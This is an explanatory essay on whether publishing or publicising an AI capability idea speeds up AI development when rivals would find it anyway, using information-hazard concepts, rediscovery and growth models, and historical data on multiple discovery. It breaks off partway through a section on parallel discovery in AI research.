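# Does publicising an AI capability idea speed up development if others would find it anyway?

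## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence has developed largely in the open. Researchers post their papers online, often with the code, and competing companies read and use one another's results. Some of those results make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build, and the people who find them have begun to question whether they should publish them all. OpenAI drew public attention to the issue in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the debate that followed. It includes a reply from a University of Washington team that had built its own fake-news generator and argued that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway.

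That disagreement was about misuse. Since then, people have also worried that each new idea brings very powerful AI closer before anyone has learned to make it safe. Others give the same reply to this worry, that somebody else would have found the idea anyway.

Suppose a researcher has found a way to train a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, at half the usual cost. She thinks rival laboratories will find it within a year. She would like to describe it in a blog post, which would bring her some credit and let students and small companies run experiments they cannot now afford. She also thinks AI is developing faster than is safe. Would the post do any harm?

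Something like this has happened with Muon, a new optimiser that Jordan, Jin and colleagues described in *Muon* (2024), on Keller Jordan's website. An optimiser is the rule by which training adjusts a network's internal numbers. Muon did well on small language models, but nobody had shown that it would work on large ones. By February 2025 a team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI had made two adjustments that let it work at scale. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reported that it was about twice as computationally efficient as AdamW, the optimiser the team compared it with. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, Muon was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the best open models of their day.

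We can't tell from this history what would have happened if Jordan and colleagues had said nothing. NVIDIA notes that researchers had been using related methods, such as Shampoo, for at least a decade, so another group may have been close behind. The field might also have kept using AdamW for years. The disagreement is about alternatives like these, which nobody can observe.

### What an idea adds, and to whom

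AI progress comes from computing power, training data, the algorithms by which models learn from that data, and the people who do the work. A *capability idea* is an insight, method or result that would help someone build a more capable or cheaper AI system. Most capability ideas improve the algorithms, though some improve the data, such as a better way of filtering it. They let developers get more from their other resources. With an optimiser that is twice as efficient, a laboratory can train the same model with half the computation, or use its existing chips to train a model that would otherwise have needed twice as many. Unlike the chips in a company's data centre, an idea can also be used by competitors, and the company that found it loses only its lead when they copy it.

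Some capability ideas need no new training. Gwern reports in *NN Inner Monologue* that in July 2020, people using the language model GPT-3, some of them through the text adventure game AI Dungeon 2, noticed that it failed at simple multiplication but could often succeed if they staged a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern offers a toy model of why this helps. If a model gets each step right with probability *P*, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *P* to the power *n*. Raising *P* from 90% to 99% therefore raises the chance of solving a five-step problem from about 60% to about 95%. Writing out the steps raises *P* by making each step easier. Gwern thinks getting the same improvement from a bigger model alone might take more than a tenfold increase in scale.

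The case also shows why we need to distinguish publishing an idea from publicising it, though people often treat the two as the same. To *publish* an idea is to make it openly available, while to *publicise* it is to draw attention to it, whether or not it was already available. The GPT-3 enthusiasts had published their idea, since they discussed it widely and anyone who came across the discussion could have used it. Several academic groups later publicised much the same trick under the names "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought", and developers began to train models routinely on worked-out reasoning.

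It is unclear whether those groups found the idea for themselves. *Independent rediscovery* means that another person, group or AI system reaches the same idea without learning it from the first finder. Gwern puts "rediscovered" in quotation marks, and the caution is reasonable because once an idea is public, it is hard to establish that a later finder had never come across it, even at second hand.

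The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if nobody had published or publicised the idea. Shevlane and Dafoe list three ways would-be attackers might get the knowledge without the publication in question. They might discover it themselves, get it from one another, or learn it from another research group's publication. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, uses the term "counterfactual rarity" for how few other people have the information already or soon will. In its summary of the literature, Nonlinear suggests judging this by how much specialised knowledge the idea takes, how counterintuitive it is, and how strong the incentives are to look for it and share it. A cheaper way to train language models scores low on rarity when judged by incentives, since every developer with a large computing bill wants one, but it might score high when judged by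 how counterintuitive it is. Nonlinear also warns against assuming that what one knows oneself, or what anyone could in principle look up, is widely known in practice.

*Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide, discusses a further complication called replaceability. If you solve a mathematical problem, the world gets the answer somewhat earlier, and the person who would have solved it later does something else instead. Similarly, the researcher's blog post would give her rivals the method, and they could use the months they would have spent looking for it on other work.

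The *head start* is how much sooner others get an idea because it was published. In her case it seems to be a year, although the calculation is less simple than that.

### Bostrom on early discoveries and hazardous information

A well-known source for the idea that a discovery matters only for how much sooner it arrives is *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. Its last chapter opens with a joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, indicates that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage at length and defends it in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014). He explains that, for Bostrom, a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, and the discoverer deserves credit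 only for the difference. Bostrom does not call the theorems unimportant, but if someone else would soon have solved the problem, the work has probably not done the world much good, however brilliant it was.

Bostrom was writing about benefits, but his reasoning also applies to harms. If a capability idea is dangerous, then on this view whoever releases it is responsible only for the harm caused by the world having it earlier. That harm could still be large, because Bostrom allows that getting an answer even slightly sooner can be immensely valuable if people use it at once, or if it is the foundation for further work that is itself important and urgent. A method that halves the cost of training would very likely meet both conditions, since laboratories could use it in their next training run and build on the resulting models.

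*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the usual term for knowledge that is risky to spread. An *information hazard* is the risk that spreading true information, or the chance that it will spread, will cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Bostrom distinguishes many kinds, including data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible.

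Drawing attention to an idea can be hazardous even if it is already published, which is why *publicise* needs to be distinguished from *publish*. This is called an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among a huge number of possible methods, so pointing to the potent ones helps even if every one of them is already in print. Nonlinear's summary gives the example of poisoning Tylenol capsules, which had been feasible for a long time before publicity led to a spate of poisonings. A developer looking for better training methods also has many published candidates and limited time to try them. AI may be making such searches more sensitive to hints. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), complained that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao was speaking of open problems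 in mathematics, and his remark doesn't establish whether AI laboratories respond to rumours about training methods in the same way.

A cheaper training method fits best under what Bostrom calls a development hazard, where progress in a field leads to greater technological or economic capabilities that have bad consequences, even when no particular enemy is involved. It is also *dual-use research* in the broad sense, meaning research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It hardly fits the narrower category often used in the life sciences, dual-use research of concern, which Nonlinear's summary describes as work whose results someone could foreseeably and directly misapply to threaten public health and safety. The researcher's method could do harm without anyone misapplying it, simply because many developers use it as she intended and AI as a whole arrives sooner.

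Bostrom adds that a development can carry a risk without being bad on balance. People disagree about whether faster AI is bad. Some think safety research needs the time, while others count the harm delay would do to people alive now. Bostrom counts this harm in a later paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), where he likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. How much a publication speeds up AI is a separate question, and someone who welcomes the speed can accept the same answer and see it as a benefit.

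### The argument in three steps

The researcher's case for posting, then, goes like this:

1. If she keeps the idea to herself, others will soon find it and it will spread without her.
2. So publishing it changes little.
3. So publishing it does little harm.

In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd suggested that researchers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) were keeping quiet about their best guesses about how advanced AI would work, to avoid speeding it up. Another commenter replied that they should worry less. The commenter argued that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by more than ten to one and that some of them are extremely clever, so it is unlikely, and rather arrogant to suppose, that one alignment researcher has had a key idea that all of them have missed and will keep missing for long. The commenter also thought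 that ideas take a few months to spread, which is about the interval between most parallel inventions. Silence would therefore slow capabilities by a tiny fraction at most, while it could slow alignment a good deal.

The head count is a good reason to expect others to find the same idea, but the commenter gives only one example to support the estimate of a few months. Conjecture, an AI company, is supposed to have kept chain-of-thought prompting to itself for a month or two while several other people came up with it independently. If Gwern's dates are right, though, the trick had been in public discussion since the summer of 2020, so the example is weak evidence of how long a properly kept secret would last. The commenter also remarks that if six months have gone by and no capabilities researcher has published your idea, there is probably a reason. The idea may not work, or a company may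 have found that it does and be keeping quiet.

How soon others would find a given idea is uncertain and depends on who they are. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication most helps people who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. A leading laboratory might find the researcher's method in a year, while a weaker one might never find it but could have it next week if she posts it.

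Even if a year is the right estimate, the conclusion that publicising the idea "changes little" assumes that having it a year sooner leaves the course of AI much the same. That assumption was one of the main points in a 2023 dispute over training models on human feedback. The extra year might make little difference if the next generation of models faces longer delays while waiting for chips or power stations. It might also bring forward everything that others build with the idea.

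The last doubt is whether "it would happen anyway" is a reason to publish. The 2023 essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticises it as a dangerous argument for pushing capabilities forward. One commenter objects, rightly, that it is an argument that the harm is small, not an argument for pushing capabilities forward. Publishing would still need some benefit to outweigh that small harm. The researcher's case has benefits, for instance to the students, but these shrink along with the harm, because if rivals are about to release the method anyway, the students would get it soon without the researcher publishing.

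Shevlane and Dafoe go further and say that researchers should not consider whether another group will publish. They should ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". One objection is that a single researcher does not decide for the field, and that her silence has no effect if the others will publish anyway. A puzzle of Häggström's shows the problem with considering only one researcher's effect. Two teams of mathematicians announced proofs of the same result, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that they worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that the proof would have taken another ten years if neither team had worked on it. By Bostrom's measure, each team's work had no value because the other team would have produced a proof anyway, yet together they brought the proof forward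 by a decade. Suppose now that three laboratories hold the same training method and each would prefer that nobody release it. If each posts the method because it expects the others to, all three predictions come true only because the laboratories acted on them.

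## How much time does publishing save if others would find the idea?

The researcher expects rival laboratories to find her training method within a year. Her confidence doesn't imply that her post would save them a full year, or that it would save them almost no time. A simple model shows how the chance of rediscovery is related to the time saved. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the true rates for an idea like hers, and only the historical record can show how often separate groups reach the same result.

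### The wait for the first rediscovery

Suppose *n* other groups could each find the idea, with a steady chance of doing so at a rate of *r* a year. If *r* = 0.5, a group that lacks the idea has roughly a 1% chance of finding it in any given week, and working alone it would take two years on average (1/*r*). The chance that a group goes *T* years without finding it is e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718, because the group must fail in every one of many short periods and the chances of failure multiply together. With *r* = 0.5, a group has a 61% chance of going one year without finding the idea.

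If the groups work independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances, e^(−*nrT*). So the chance that somebody finds the idea within *T* years is

1 − e^(−*nrT*)

The groups' rates add up, so five groups with a rate of 0.5 each are as fast as one group with a rate of 2.5. For *n* groups with a rate of *r* each, the average wait for the first success is 1/(*nr*) years. Economists have long used this set-up to study races between firms. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) let each firm choose how much to spend on the race. He found that each firm spends less as more rivals enter, but the first discovery still comes sooner.

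With *n* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the chance of rediscovery within a year is 92%, and the average wait is 1/2.5 of a year, or 4.8 months. The researcher can therefore be right that someone will almost certainly find her method within the year, even though publishing it would save nearly five months on average. That average includes cases in which a rival succeeds next week and the 8% of cases in which nobody succeeds for more than a year. For publication to save only a week on average, each of the five groups would have to be able to find the method by itself in about five weeks.

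The same arithmetic applies to publicising an idea that is already public but obscure. Here *r* is the rate at which a group either works the idea out or comes across it, and publicising it saves the wait until one of these happens. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, that wait was a few years for chain-of-thought prompting.

### When the finders keep quiet

So far the calculation gives the wait until *somebody* else has the idea. The others have it at that moment only if the finder publishes straight away. Suppose instead that a share *p* of finders publish and the rest keep the idea to themselves, and consider one particular rival among the *n*. It can find the idea itself, at rate *r*. It can also read about the idea once one of the other *n* − 1 groups has found and published it, which happens at rate *pr* for each of those groups. Adding these rates together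 gives an average wait of

1/(*r*(1 + *p*(*n* − 1))) years

If every finder publishes (*p* = 1), the head start is the same 4.8 months as before. If a fifth of them publish, it is about 13 months. If none do, the rival has to find the idea alone, which takes two years. Secrecy makes the head start five times as long, even with the same number of groups and the same skill. The researcher's own post therefore makes more difference when her rivals are more secretive.

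The 13-month figure is a little too low. The formula assumes that publications arrive at a steady rate, but each group finds the idea only once. The longer nobody publishes, the more likely it is that some groups have already found the idea and decided not to publish. When each finder publishes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the exact average is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)/(*npr*). This gives 16 months when *p* is 0.2 and doesn't change the other two figures.

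Even if others will find an idea, it may therefore take years for everyone to have it. If all five groups keep quiet, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them has the idea within a year, but less than a 1% chance that all five do. On average, the last group gets it after more than four and a half years. If the researcher hears that a rival is already using her method, she has excellent evidence that others will find it, but very little that everyone will have it.

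*p* is hard to estimate for AI companies. One hint comes from John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues, who looked at all 317 private AI companies valued at more than a billion dollars at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led the work on a scientific paper or preprint, according to 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report. However, the study left out technical reports and blog posts, which many AI companies prefer, and the researcher has a blog post in mind. It also counted companies rather than ideas, and a company that publishes some of its ideas may hold back the best ones.

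The models themselves show signs that some ideas spread and others stay secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and separated the effect of computing power from progress common to the whole field and from lasting differences between companies. The common progress cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5. The differences between companies explained 14–18% of the variation in scores, so some companies do seem to have something that others lack, though it may be better data or engineering and not a secret idea. The factor of 7.5 doesn't reveal *p* either, because five laboratories that each found the same trick in secret would improve together, just as they would if one of them had published it.

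Secrets can also leak. *Simultaneous Model of Innovation, Secrecy, and Patent Policy* (Kultti, Takalo and Toikka, 2006) models firms that may reach the same innovation independently, and assumes that every trade secret has some chance of getting out, for instance through employees. A rival waiting for the idea gains as much from a prompt leak as from a publication, so *p* should include leaks. If a fifth of finders publish and a quarter of the others soon leak, *p* is 0.4 and the formula gives a wait of about nine months. Companies try to keep *p* low. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish, because they worry about trade secrets.

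Kultti and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that *p* is a fixed number. Where patents are available, a firm that expects its rivals to reach the same invention can't safely keep it secret, because a rival may patent it first. This gives the firm a motive to file for a patent, which discloses the invention. In such an industry, the ideas that others are most likely to find are also the ones that finders are most likely to disclose. AI companies may feel less of this pressure. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas quoted in the Chinese report, thinks AI companies usually gain little by disclosing technical advances, whereas drug companies can publish their findings and still protect them with patents.

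Even a published idea takes work to use. Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the originator of an idea may be the only one using it for a while because others need time and effort to copy and implement it. A rival that would otherwise have learned the researcher's method from someone else's paper faces this delay either way, so the delay doesn't change how much time her publication saves it. A rival that would have built its own working version saves less time than the formula suggests, because it must first get the researcher's method to work.

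Which wait matters depends on who will build advanced AI. If it will be whichever group finds such methods first, the relevant figure is 4.8 months, even in a secretive field. If it will be one particular laboratory, the relevant figure is how long that laboratory would have waited, and the post does not help it at all if it already has the method. In that case, developers who are further behind gain the most. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says these developers' progress could slow substantially if frontier companies stop their innovations from spreading, but predicts that they will catch up in the long run as long as some progress is still shared.

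### From a head start to an earlier arrival

Let *h* be the head start, meaning how much sooner everyone gets the idea because it is published. Publishing usually brings advanced AI forward by much less than *h*, and how much less depends on the kind of idea.

Take first an idea that gives a one-off gain. Let *C* be the level of AI technology, measured for instance by how much developers can get out of a given amount of computation, and suppose the idea multiplies *C* by 1 + *a* and changes nothing else. With *a* = 0.1 it is a 10% gain. Suppose too that *C* grows exponentially, so that its increase at any time is proportional to the level already reached:

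d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

Over the head start, this growth multiplies *C* by e^(*kh*). The idea multiplies *C* by a further (1 + *a*), at the start of that period if the researcher publishes today, or at the end if she says nothing. Either way, *C* has been multiplied by (1 + *a*) × e^(*kh*) by the end of the head start. From then on, *C* follows the same curve in both cases, and every later milestone falls on the same date.

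If capabilities grow exponentially, following d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, an early gain gives the field a lead that doesn't grow with time. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made this point in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which had argued, as many people expect, that small early gains snowball. He replied that the lead is however long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. For a fractional gain *a* and a yearly growth rate *k*, that is ln(1 + *a*)/*k* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and its own calculation assumes that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a 10% gain puts the field about a month ahead. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, the highest estimate the paper lists,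 the lead is about two weeks. This lead disappears once others would have had the idea.

Other ideas make the *pace* of research faster. A better tool for running experiments might let researchers do everything 2% more quickly from then on. If they get the tool *h* sooner, then during the head start they complete 1.02*h* years' worth of work at the old pace, which is 0.02*h* more than they would have done without it. After that the pace is the same in both histories, so the extra work remains as a permanent lead. At the new pace that work takes 0.02*h*/1.02 years, slightly less than 2% of *h*. With a head start of 4.8 months, later dates move forward by about three days. More generally, if an idea multiplies the pace by *g*, the lasting shift is

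*h*(1 − 1/*g*)

If nobody else would ever have thought of the tool, publishing it would save far more time, and ten years' worth of research would finish about ten weeks early. So "others would find it anyway" is a very good argument here, provided that the head start is a matter of months.

Another commenter on the same essay, from the research group AI Impacts, gave a little evidence about which kind of idea is more common. In unpublished work on advances in AI and other technologies, a large advance did not seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterwards, as one would expect if most advances were one-off gains. The commenter warned that there was little data and that the statistics were far from rigorous.

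A one-off gain can also turn into a faster pace if AI systems help to improve AI. A simple way to allow for this is to write

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^(1+*b*)

When *b* is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. When *b* is positive, the percentage growth rate, *kC*^*b*, rises as the technology improves. Multiplying *C* by 1 + *a* then multiplies the growth rate by (1 + *a*)^*b*. A field that has the gain passes through the same proportional steps as a field without it, only (1 + *a*)^*b* times as fast. That is a change of pace, so we can put *g* = (1 + *a*)^*b* into the previous formula, and the lasting shift is

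*h*(1 − (1 + *a*)^(−*b*))

For *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, this is 4.7% of the head start, or about a week. The researcher's method, which doubles efficiency (*a* = 1), would bring later dates forward by about six weeks.

All these shifts are proportional to *h*, so the average head start can be used as *h* in the formulas. The table shows how far subsequent dates move for a single rival that would otherwise have had to wait for the idea.

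| Share of finders who publish | Rival's average wait | One-off gain, exponential growth | 2% faster pace | 10% gain, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.8 months | none | 3 days | 7 days |
| One fifth | 13 months | none | 8 days | 19 days |
| None | 2 years | none | 14 days | 34 days |

The last column describes self-sustaining growth, which may not have begun. Cunningham and colleagues call growth self-sustaining if it would speed up even with the number of researchers and the supply of chips held fixed, which here means that *b* is above zero. They calculate that this requires each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which puts *b* below zero for now, though they think the figure has been rising lately. Taken literally, the formula then gives a small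 *negative* shift. Early publication would slightly delay later milestones, because the field would spend the head start at a level where further gains are harder to find. This assumes the idea is worth the same 10% whenever it comes, and whether early gains really lead to slower progress later in this way is disputed.

### Where the model fails

A constant *r* means that the idea is as easy to find today as it will be in three years. But ideas often become findable only when something else changes. One commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the essay's account of chain-of-thought prompting for this reason, arguing that laboratories had discussed the trick many times and that it became popular roughly when models became good enough to benefit from it. Suppose the researcher's method needs a kind of chip that will not be common for another year, and that nobody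 else will think of the method before then. The average wait for the first rediscovery rises from 4.8 months to nearly 17. But her rivals could do little with the method for the first twelve months, so the longer head start may not help them much more.

The rate of discovery can also fall. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) shows that when firms don't know how hard an innovation is, each month without success makes them more pessimistic, and they cut their spending or leave the race. An idea that nobody has found for some time may then take much longer to find than a constant rate implies.

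The model also assumes that the groups' successes are independent. Laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they are likely to try the same things and miss the same things. Bessen and Maskin (2009) describe the possible range in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*. If one group has a 40% chance of success, two groups together have a chance between 40% and 80%, depending on how much their approaches overlap. Independent groups would reach 64%. If five laboratories are so similar that they count as only two independent ones, the average wait for the first rediscovery is a year.

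Uncertainty about the idea's difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.9, because the idea is easy, or 0.1, because it is hard. The average rate is still 0.5, but the wait for the first of five groups is under three months if the idea is easy and two years if it is hard, an average of about 13 months. A researcher who uses her best guess for *r* in the formula will therefore underestimate the time that publishing saves, and the less sure she is of the guess, the larger the error. Rivals may be uncertain too. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that competitors can learn from a firm's success at an intermediate stage that the project is easier than they feared, so they can expect to finish sooner. A laboratory that keeps a method secret but releases a visibly better product might have this effect.

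A more serious problem for the small shifts in the table is that ideas depend on one another and on computing power. An idea's "10%" gain may not be fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the innovations it tested gave small improvements that were the same at every scale. According to its extrapolations, 88% of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of computation came from two changes whose value grows with scale. One was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If such an idea comes out early, it may help little during the head start and much more afterwards, when others would have found it anyway.

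The shift can also be much larger when ideas depend on one another. In Bessen and Maskin's model, each invention builds on the one before, and an imitator may have ideas that the original inventor lacks. Suppose nobody can find a second idea until they have the researcher's method, and nobody can find a third until they have the second. Publishing the method *h* sooner then brings each later idea forward by *h* too. If advanced AI depends on the last idea in that chain and nothing else delays it, it also arrives *h* sooner, which is months or years instead of days. If the obstacle is a shortage of chips, or an unrelated idea that nobody has had yet, publishing the method may not change the date at all.

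Publishing a one-off gain leaves no lasting shift once others would have found the method themselves, but it has its full effect if advanced AI would have arrived before then. With efficiency tripling every year, a 10% gain brings the arrival forward by about a month. If the method is the last thing needed to build advanced AI, publishing it brings the arrival forward by the entire time others would have taken to find it. How likely a laboratory is to still lack the method at that stage depends heavily on secrecy. For a laboratory two years away from building advanced AI, the chance is below 1% if all five groups would publish what they find, and 37% if none of them would.

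## How often do separate groups reach the same idea?

The researcher's belief that rivals will find her method within a year is a guess about one idea. She could compare it with the historical record of *multiple discovery*, in which two or more people or groups reach the same result separately. Scholars have collected many such cases since the early nineteenth century. But these collections can't show how common multiple discovery is, because they leave out ideas that only one person had. Estimates of how many discoveries are multiple range from nearly all to about one in five thousand, and much of the disagreement comes from what people count.

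### Multiple discovery as a matter of chance

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early collection of multiple discoveries in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they listed 148 inventions, each made independently by several people at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Well-known examples of multiple discovery include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), evolution by natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents at nearly the same time.

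Robert Merton, another sociologist, took the idea furthest. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he suggested that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He added that people had been rediscovering this hypothesis for centuries. Two years earlier, he had made the bolder claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those with only one known finder (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). According to the historian Brooke, Merton saw these singletons as "forestalled multiples", which someone else would have discovered if the first finder had not. Part of his evidence was scientists' concern for priority, which makes sense only if they expect rivals.

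If Merton was right, the first step of the researcher's argument holds for every idea, but his claim is hard to test. A discovery with two finders supports it, and so does a discovery with one, as long as we assume that the others gave up. Scientists' anxiety about priority shows only that they believe they have rivals. The physicist Henry Cavendish provides better evidence. He left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them independently. But this could take decades. Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Ohm published it in 1827.

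In *Independent Discovery in Science and Technology* (1978), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton treated the number of finders as a matter of chance. Suppose that many people might find an idea and that each has only a small probability of doing so. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If ideas have λ finders on average, the probability that an idea has exactly *k* finders is

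e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

One can use this formula to estimate λ even from a list that contains only multiples, because ideas with three finders should be λ/3 times as common as ideas with two. The formula also implies that nobody finds 37% of ideas when λ is 1, so multiple discoveries can be common even if not every discovery is inevitable.

Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner challenged this account in *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change* (1983). Simonton's formula assumes that one person's success has no effect on anyone else's chances, but scientists hear about discoveries and stop looking for them. Brannigan and Wanner preferred a model in which each discovery makes another one less likely. Simonton responded with an analysis of their model in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (1986). Whichever formula fits the old lists better,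 their objection matters to the researcher. She wants to know how many people would find her idea if she said nothing, but history mostly records how many found an idea when the first finder was free to announce it.

### Counting ideas and counting finders

Even if the simple Poisson model is correct, it produces two different figures for how often ideas have more than one finder. An example is a set of 1,000 ideas with an average of one finder each.

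| Finders per idea | Number of ideas | Number of finders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 0 |
| One | 368 | 368 |
| Two | 184 | 368 |
| Three | 61 | 184 |
| Four or more | 19 | 80 |

Somebody finds 632 of these ideas, and 264 of those (42%) are multiples, meaning they have at least two finders. But only 368 of the 1,000 finders are alone with their idea, so any given finder has a 63% chance that someone else also finds the same one.

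The second figure is higher because an idea with three finders counts once among the ideas and three times among the finders. Each of the 632 found ideas has one first finder, and someone else later found 264 of those ideas. The 368 later finders all share their idea with at least one other finder.

The researcher's chance of being followed would be 42% if she knew she was the first to have her method, and 63% if she had no idea of her place in the order. Her actual chance is somewhere in between, because the method is unpublished, which rules out an earlier finder who publishes everything but not one who kept quiet. The more secretive her rivals are, the closer her chance is to 63%.

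Both figures depend on λ being the same for every idea, and it evidently isn't. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined journal articles from 1900 to 2020 and picked out 12,564 influential ones that later authors tended to cite without also citing the work those articles built on. They took this as a sign that the new article had displaced the older work, and they counted articles as the same discovery if they had displaced the same predecessor. Discoveries with many finders were much more common than a Poisson distribution predicts, both in this sample and in the historical cases collected by Merton (264) and later by Simonton (1,434).

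We would expect a long tail if a few ideas attract many researchers and most attract hardly any. Suppose that 10% of ideas have 9.1 finders on average and the other 90% have 0.1. The overall average is still one, but 56% of the ideas that are found have more than one finder, and 92% of finders have an idea that someone else also finds. Yet when someone finds one of the obscure ideas, the chance that anyone else will find it is less than 10%. A researcher can therefore learn very little from an average over all ideas unless she knows which kind hers is.

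Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but they define "the same discovery" loosely. For example, they describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix structure of DNA independently, although James Watson and Francis Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they published. Papers in the sample shared a field with the work they displaced 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. But the study divides all of science into only 292 fields, so two papers can share a field and a predecessor and still solve different problems. The sample also excludes conference papers, and much AI research is published at conferences.

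### What happens when someone keeps complete records

Measuring how often separate groups reach the same idea requires a nearly complete record of ideas, including those of people who were not first. Structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has something close to this. Teams normally submit a finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until they publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on the same protein without knowing each other's results. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of this research, reports that they found separate teams making the same discovery for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

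The review found similar rates elsewhere. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. The rate for patents is far lower. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor rather than the first applicant, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the some 6.3 million successful applications.

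These rates cover only near-simultaneous discovery, so someone might still find an idea later even if nobody else has it now. New Things Under the Sun roughly estimates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is a constant 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At a constant 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. The five rival groups in the earlier model had a 92% chance of finding the researcher's method within one year. Their combined rate was about eighty times the rate implied by the protein figure for a typical idea.

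AI research moves faster than structural biology, which closes part of the gap. If a three-month project has a 3% risk of someone else finishing first, the risk over a year is about 11%. The importance of the idea may account for a larger part. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations a protein's structure would attract, using only what scientists knew before they started, and found many more teams working on the promising ones. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. New Things Under the Sun concludes that an idea is likely to have several finders if people can see in advance that it will matter. If its importance becomes clear only afterwards, it may be decades before someone else finds it.

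The researcher's method has features of both, since any developer can see the value of cheaper training but few may think of her way of achieving it. The fact that many groups are working on a problem is weak evidence that someone else will soon find a particular solution.

During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended, which suggests that scientists were less likely to reach the same ideas when they couldn't read each other's work. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had spent twenty years asking everyone in America who might help with a certain problem before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

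This evidence is closer to the researcher's situation than any list of multiples, because the separated scientists actually lacked the other side's publications. It suggests that separate groups drift towards different questions, but it doesn't establish that they missed each other's most important results. Commercial AI laboratories also have less room to drift than mathematicians on opposite sides of the Iron Curtain, because they all sell similar products and hire one another's staff.

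### Parallel discovery in AI research

No confidential archive like the Protein Data Bank exists for AI ideas, so researchers have looked for parallel discoveries in citation patterns. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, developed the method on physics papers, training a model on the citation network to give each paper a position that depends on the later work that builds on it. Two papers that report the same discovery should end up close together, because later authors use them in the same way. Among some 330,000 physics papers, Kim and colleagues found 18,417 pairs from the same year that were each other's closest neighbours.

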